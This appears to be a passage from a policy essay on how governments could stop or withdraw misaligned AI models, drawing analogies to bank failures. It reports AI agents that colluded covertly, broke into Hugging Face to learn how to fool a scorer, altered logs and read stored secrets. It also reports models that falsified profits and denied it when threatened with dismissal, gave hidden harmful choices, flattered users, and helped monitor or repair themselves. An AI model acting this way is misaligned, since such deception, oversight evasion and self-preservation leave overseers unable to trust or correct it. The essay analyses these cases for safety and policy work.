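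Kulveit and colleagues warn that economic growth could hide this. Suppose workers receive 60% of national income, roughly the share that they cite for the United States. If the economy then grows by 5% a year while the workers' share shrinks by 3% a year, after 25 years

workers' share = 60% × 0.97²⁵ ≈ 28%

workers' total income = 1.05²⁵ × 0.97²⁵ ≈ 1.58 times its starting level

Workers would be 58% richer but would have lost more than half their share of the economy, and with it much of their influence over what the economy produces. Few would see an emergency in any one year.

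People who noticed the trend might still find it hard to reverse. Competition would penalise companies that kept humans in charge, as in MIRI's example of the two investment firms. Companies that gained from replacing people could also spend their profits on lobbying and changing public opinion, which would make further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues think that governments could share out the profits from AI, but that this would leave people dependent on governments that no longer needed them.

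All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its users asked, so it differs from the danger of a misaligned model. Withdrawing one provider's model would do little about it, and there would be no particular day on which a regulator had to decide. This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has observed the whole process. It might not run its course, because voters might insist on keeping people in important jobs while they still had the power to do so.

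Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking figures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount they spend without supervision. A government could then set a limit in advance, much as Congress did for a bank's equity. Unlike the figures for banks, these AI figures do not exist yet.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez tried to measure how often harmful AI systems are stopped, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents using instructions Perez had written beforehand. Perez resolved the models' disagreements under a fixed procedure and excluded incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

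| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company withdrew the system | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff worked in real time | 32 |
| No stop, although someone could have stopped it | 340 |
| No stop, mainly because nobody had the legal authority | 506 |
| No stop, mainly because the technology was missing | 126 |

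The system was not stopped in 972 incidents, or 80%. In 340 of these, someone could have acted, and that number is the closest we have to a count of failures to act. These cases suggest that people who have the power to stop a system don't always use it.

In many of the incidents behind the 80% figure, the harm was over before anyone could have intervened, and Perez did not count a later withdrawal as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot knocked into a small child in a Californian shopping mall. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the incident counts as having no stop. The figure therefore does not mean that officials knowingly left four in five dangerous systems running. The database also covers only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a system that was quietly stopped before it did harm.

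The reasons systems were not stopped are less certain than the total number that were not. The two language models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped a system in roughly 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because the incidents were difficult or serious, and corrected five. The legal category is large partly because Perez put harmful AI-generated content such as deepfakes there. Someone who thinks such content is technically impossible to filter reliably would move many of those incidents to the technical category.

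Systems that acted with little supervision were stopped more often than simple tools, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%. This is mildly reassuring, but there were only 120 such incidents, and many involved vehicles or robots. They are weak evidence of how officials would treat a misaligned model that hospitals and banks depended on.

### Who has the power to order a stop

When a bank fails, one authority closes it and another, usually the FDIC, takes charge of its assets. The law clearly defines what each must do. Perez looked for similar powers and duties in forty laws, technical standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Just three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation.

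The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but leaves private companies to press it. The European Commission can also order the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. With so many officials entitled to act, each may expect another to do it. Vietnam has the clearest arrangement, since developers and providers must respond to a serious incident with measures such as suspending the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension.

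The United States has no federal law of this kind, and the government used export controls to force Fable out of service. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a provider to shut down a system after certain incidents.

Perez's survey is probably incomplete, and it leaves out laws on particular activities, such as driving, that may allow officials to stop an AI system. Fable also shows that a government can find the power it needs when it wants to act. A legal duty matters more when officials would rather wait. Existing rules often provide little pressure then, because many leave the judgment of whether the danger is serious enough to a provider or customer that would lose money by stopping.

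### Permission that expires

Governments could make shutdown the default by letting a model run only for a fixed period. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would need a new licence after a set amount of computing. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a simpler approach for AI agents, which can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved to another job. Each agent would have a named owner and an expiry date, and would stop on that date unless someone renewed it.

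If permission to run a model expired after 90 days, an official with doubts about the model could take it out of service by not signing the renewal. Omission bias would then favour caution. An official who did sign would also be answerable for keeping the model in service, whereas no one has to be when permission has no expiry date.

Perez notes that the value of such a licence would depend on who decided whether to renew it and on what evidence. Renewal could easily become a formality, because if a lapse would shut down hospital systems, the official deciding on renewal would be under much the same pressure as one who had to order a withdrawal. A clerical mistake could also stop a safe model. A regulator could reduce both problems by licensing only providers whose most important customers had already tested a fallback.

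## What changes when the source of danger can act for itself

The bankers who made a bad loan may do a great deal to keep it on the bank's books, although the loan itself does nothing. Japanese banks renegotiated loans to avoid reporting losses, insolvent American thrifts took big risks to try to recover, and well-connected banks lobbied for rescue money. Lehman Brothers temporarily moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet around the ends of the first two quarters of 2008 to look less indebted. Bank supervisors have always dealt with people who know when an inspection is coming and have reasons to mislead the inspector.

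An AI provider's executives could do all of these things too, but its product might also affect the government's decision about what to do with it. When American regulators took over Silicon Valley Bank, they removed the managers, and the remaining bonds and loans could not mislead anyone. A government that took over an AI provider and dismissed its executives would still have the misaligned model, which might behave well while officials examined it or give them slanted advice about its own future.

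The evidence for this is uneven:

| What a model might do | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Behave better when people examine it | Shown only in tests |
| Influence the users and officials who consult it | Conjectured |
| Do the work of its own repair | Observed, though sabotage of that work is conjectured |
| Win defenders among its users | Observed as attachment, not as a strategy |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

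The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest case so far of AI agents working against the systems meant to check them. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. An agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software to obtain a secret code, and an automated scorer marked the result. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), and some of the 898 were unintentionally impossible.

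OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face. Among 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours, over 90% joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group.

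Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the exercises. They expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject codes obtained that way, so they looked for ways to fool it. They apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check that record. The agents could have submitted the codes and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

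They also showed little concern for their own results. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own attempts at the exercises, because the findings would help other agents. This behavior does not fit the popular picture of a machine fighting to preserve itself.

METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove confidential material from the report. They could not run the model mainly responsible, and their task did not include judging whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

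### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. By then, OpenAI had received several warnings, according to its own account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents going online without permission |
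| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff on call decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, security staff open an investigation; they later rebuild the affected system, which happens to erase the message board |
| 8 July | With testing under way again, agents create a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents find a way into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
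| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face |

OpenAI made the connection almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The decision on 27 June resembles forbearance on a small scale. People who could have stopped the test had evidence of a problem and let the test continue, though the agents had done nothing to persuade them. A model does not need to influence the people in charge if they already prefer to carry on. The staff on call that day had far less at stake than a regulator whose order would interrupt hospitals.

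### Behaving better when examined

At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in places. The alterations METR found were small trials, and in every case it saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. METR cannot rule out larger alterations that it missed, because better forgeries are harder to spot.

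Altering records goes further than deliberately underperforming on a test, which leading models did in the experiments Mehta cites. Both behaviors occurred during evaluations. There is no well-documented case of a model in ordinary use misleading its examiners to avoid being withdrawn.

Even so, the possibility changes what a good test result is worth. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. They have a test that passes every sound model and catches a share *d* of misaligned ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned is

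0.1 × (1 − *d*) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9]

With *d* at 90%, a pass lowers the chance that the model is misaligned from 10% to about 1%. If a misaligned model recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test catches only 45% of misaligned models, and a pass lowers the chance to about 6%. If a misaligned model always recognises the test, the chance stays at 10% after a pass.

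Lehman's accounts had the same weakness, but investigators could later reconstruct the firm's actions from records held by others. Officials examining a model would also need records that it could not alter, which is hard to ensure. Axios reports that during the July incident, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

### Models threatened with dismissal

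The July agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had threatened to withdraw them. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do under such a threat by giving four models the job of a company's financial manager. Each model had to read the accounts, calculate the year's profit and report it to the board. The instructions made clear that consecutive losses would lead to the model's dismissal and that its work might not be fully monitored. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. The researchers ran the exercise five times with each model.

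| Year | Company's result | Runs with a false profit in the report | Runs in which the model overwrote the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2021 | Profit | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2022 | Loss | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 2023 | Loss | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 2024 | Loss | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Three of the four models denied changing the data even when the researchers showed them the evidence. A dishonest banker might do nearly the same. The models reported accurately in the profitable years, so incompetence doesn't explain the changes.

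The researchers then tested 20 models on 1,000 short scenarios they had written. In each, an AI system faced a crisis and had to choose between acting ethically, at the risk of a shutdown, and protecting itself by causing harm. Models had to give both a "superficial thought" for users to see and an "inner thought" that would stay hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its visible answers and 92.7% of its hidden ones. Grok 4's figures were 2.7% and 68.2%. Claude Opus 4.1 chose harm in only 2.9% of its hidden answers, though it refused to answer about a third of the time.

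These hidden answers are weak evidence about what the models would do. Telling a model to write down a secret thought that differs from its public one comes close to asking it to play a villain. The study's results suggest the format mattered a lot. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, chose harm in 45.9% of its hidden answers but only 4.1% of the time when the researchers asked it for a single answer. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 25.8% to 8.2%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to reveal a model's real thoughts, and say they are not trying to show that models have personalities.

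The financial experiment is more convincing because it recorded what the models did with files. But it was a simulation with only 20 runs a year, and the researchers had supplied the threat, the opportunity and a hint that nobody was watching. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The experiment shows that some models could behave this way, but not how often a model in a real company would.

### Advising the people who decide

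Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of about 250,000 conversations with Claude. Such reliance would give a model the opportunity to influence people, but it is not evidence that any model has slanted its advice to protect itself.

Small errors in such advice could matter. In the earlier illustration, a $20 billion withdrawal paid for itself after four months. Suppose the official preparing that estimate asks the model for help. If its answers raise the cost of withdrawal to $25 billion and halve the monthly chance of harm to 0.5%, then

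break-even time = $25 billion ÷ $2.5 billion a month = 10 months

Neither change would look outrageous in a briefing paper, since nobody knows the true figures. The model could make them even without an aim of its own, because models often agree with the person using them, and an official who already hopes to avoid a withdrawal may phrase the question in a way that invites agreement.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident came close to this situation. METR analysed the transcripts with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose agents had taken part in the incident. The analysis missed some of the altered records. METR thinks this was mostly because the alterations were complicated, and there is no sign that the model was protecting other agents. But the investigators had too much to read without help from some AI system.

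Agents influenced one another in July. Some acted as recruiters and put heavy pressure on others to take part in risky experiments. In another case, an agent paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline, according to OpenAI. When a provider uses one model to monitor another, the monitor may likewise read messages written to change its behaviour.

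### Doing the work of its own repair

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share at just over 80% in May. These figures don't show who decided what the code should do, so Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) puts this share at 26%.

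That share had been under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude did none of the measured work entirely without people. To produce the estimate, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks into categories. Claude then studied how the company carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each category was, so the estimate of Claude's role itself depends on Claude's judgement.

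AI also does safety research. In one project described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap the research targeted, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. If a model turned out to be misaligned, its developer would very probably want AI's help fixing it.

People check only a small part of this work. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's automated monitors examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked roughly 20,000 (about 0.002%). Another flags about 100,000 conversation records a week, and about 50 reach a human reviewer. Even if those are the right 50 to review, a fault the monitors don't detect could go unnoticed for a long time.

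Withdrawing a misaligned model from customers might not end the danger, because the provider's engineers could still use the model to write the repair. The model might then leave its fault in place or pass it on to a successor. Nobody has shown this happening, but Anthropic considers a gradual version possible, in which rare cases of misalignment compound as AI systems build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

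Officials could forbid the provider to use the suspect model in its own repair, but this might be expensive. If the ban cut the monthly chance of a successful repair from 25% to 10%, the average wait would rise from 4 months to 10. If the fallback cost customers $3 billion a month in lost output, the extra six months would cost them $18 billion. An older model or a rival's could do some of the repair work and reduce that cost, if it did not share the fault.

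### Users who defend a model

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, until then the main model in ChatGPT, the same day. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. The complaints led OpenAI to change its decision the next day, when Sam Altman said that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. No regulator had ordered the withdrawal, and no company depended on reversing it.

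Nothing suggests that GPT-4o tried to bring this about. A simpler explanation is that developers train models partly on what users like, so users become fond of them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people excessively, and it traced the problem partly to training on users' ratings.

The people who protested GPT-4o's withdrawal wanted that particular model, and OpenAI's offer of a more capable one did not satisfy them. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, by contrast, would have been content with the same money in any other bank. A model can therefore be hard to withdraw even when another could easily do its work.

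Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its withdrawal but did not prevent it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A government withdrawing a dangerous model would have a stronger reason to go through with it than OpenAI had, because it would be acting to prevent harm rather than to simplify a product range.

### What the sceptics say

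Sceptics can accept all of these findings and still doubt that present models could protect themselves from withdrawal. To keep itself in service, a model would need an aim that lasted across millions of separate conversations and the ability to act on it unnoticed. The July agents had neither. They interfered with one another's work, ignored requests to pause, and described their plans in written reasoning that OpenAI could read, making little effort to disguise it.

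The agents' aim also came from the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found that part of the behaviour had an ordinary cause in earlier training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the rules. The survival experiments also fit the sceptics' view, since the models acted badly after researchers wrote a threat into their instructions. In October, METR judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, mainly because models' capabilities are limited, which also supports that view.

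The sceptics have a strong case on stable aims, since there is no good evidence that any model has pursued its own survival over weeks, let alone through politics. Their point about ability is weaker. Agents with no lasting aims still broke into another company and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems because they were trying to pass a test. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". An agent pursuing almost any task also has a reason to avoid interruption, since it can't finish once someone stops it.

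### What follows for a rescue

If the sceptics are right, a misaligned model is more like a faulty machine than a dishonest banker. Officials could concentrate on the provider's staff, who may hide problems for the usual human reasons. Replacing the managers would remove the people most likely to mislead the government, as it does at a bank. Test results would still be uncertain, but the model would not be trying to distort them. The four-month break-even time in the earlier illustration would also hold.

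If they are wrong, the expected harm from waiting grows each month, because a model in service can gain access, users and influence over time. Suppose the monthly chance of a $500 billion disaster starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point each month. The expected harm is $5 billion in the first month, $7.5 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third, for a total of $22.5 billion. A withdrawal that costs $20 billion would then pay for itself in under three months, instead of the four it would take if the chance stayed at 1%.

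A takeover would also achieve less. The government could give the company's engineers orders, but it would still need computers that the model could not tamper with and people or tools that could check the repair. Legal authority to stop a system does not help if the system can evade the attempt. In the incidents Perez studied where nobody stopped the system, the missing element was mostly technical when the system had acted with little supervision, and mostly legal for most other kinds of harm.

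Officials will have to choose precautions before anyone settles this disagreement. Some are easy enough to take whichever side is right. A regulator can keep test records where the model can't reach them, and can have people or another developer's model prepare the advice on withdrawal. These steps would also catch accidental errors. Barring the model from helping with its own repair could add months to the work, so officials would want some evidence of misalignment before insisting on it.
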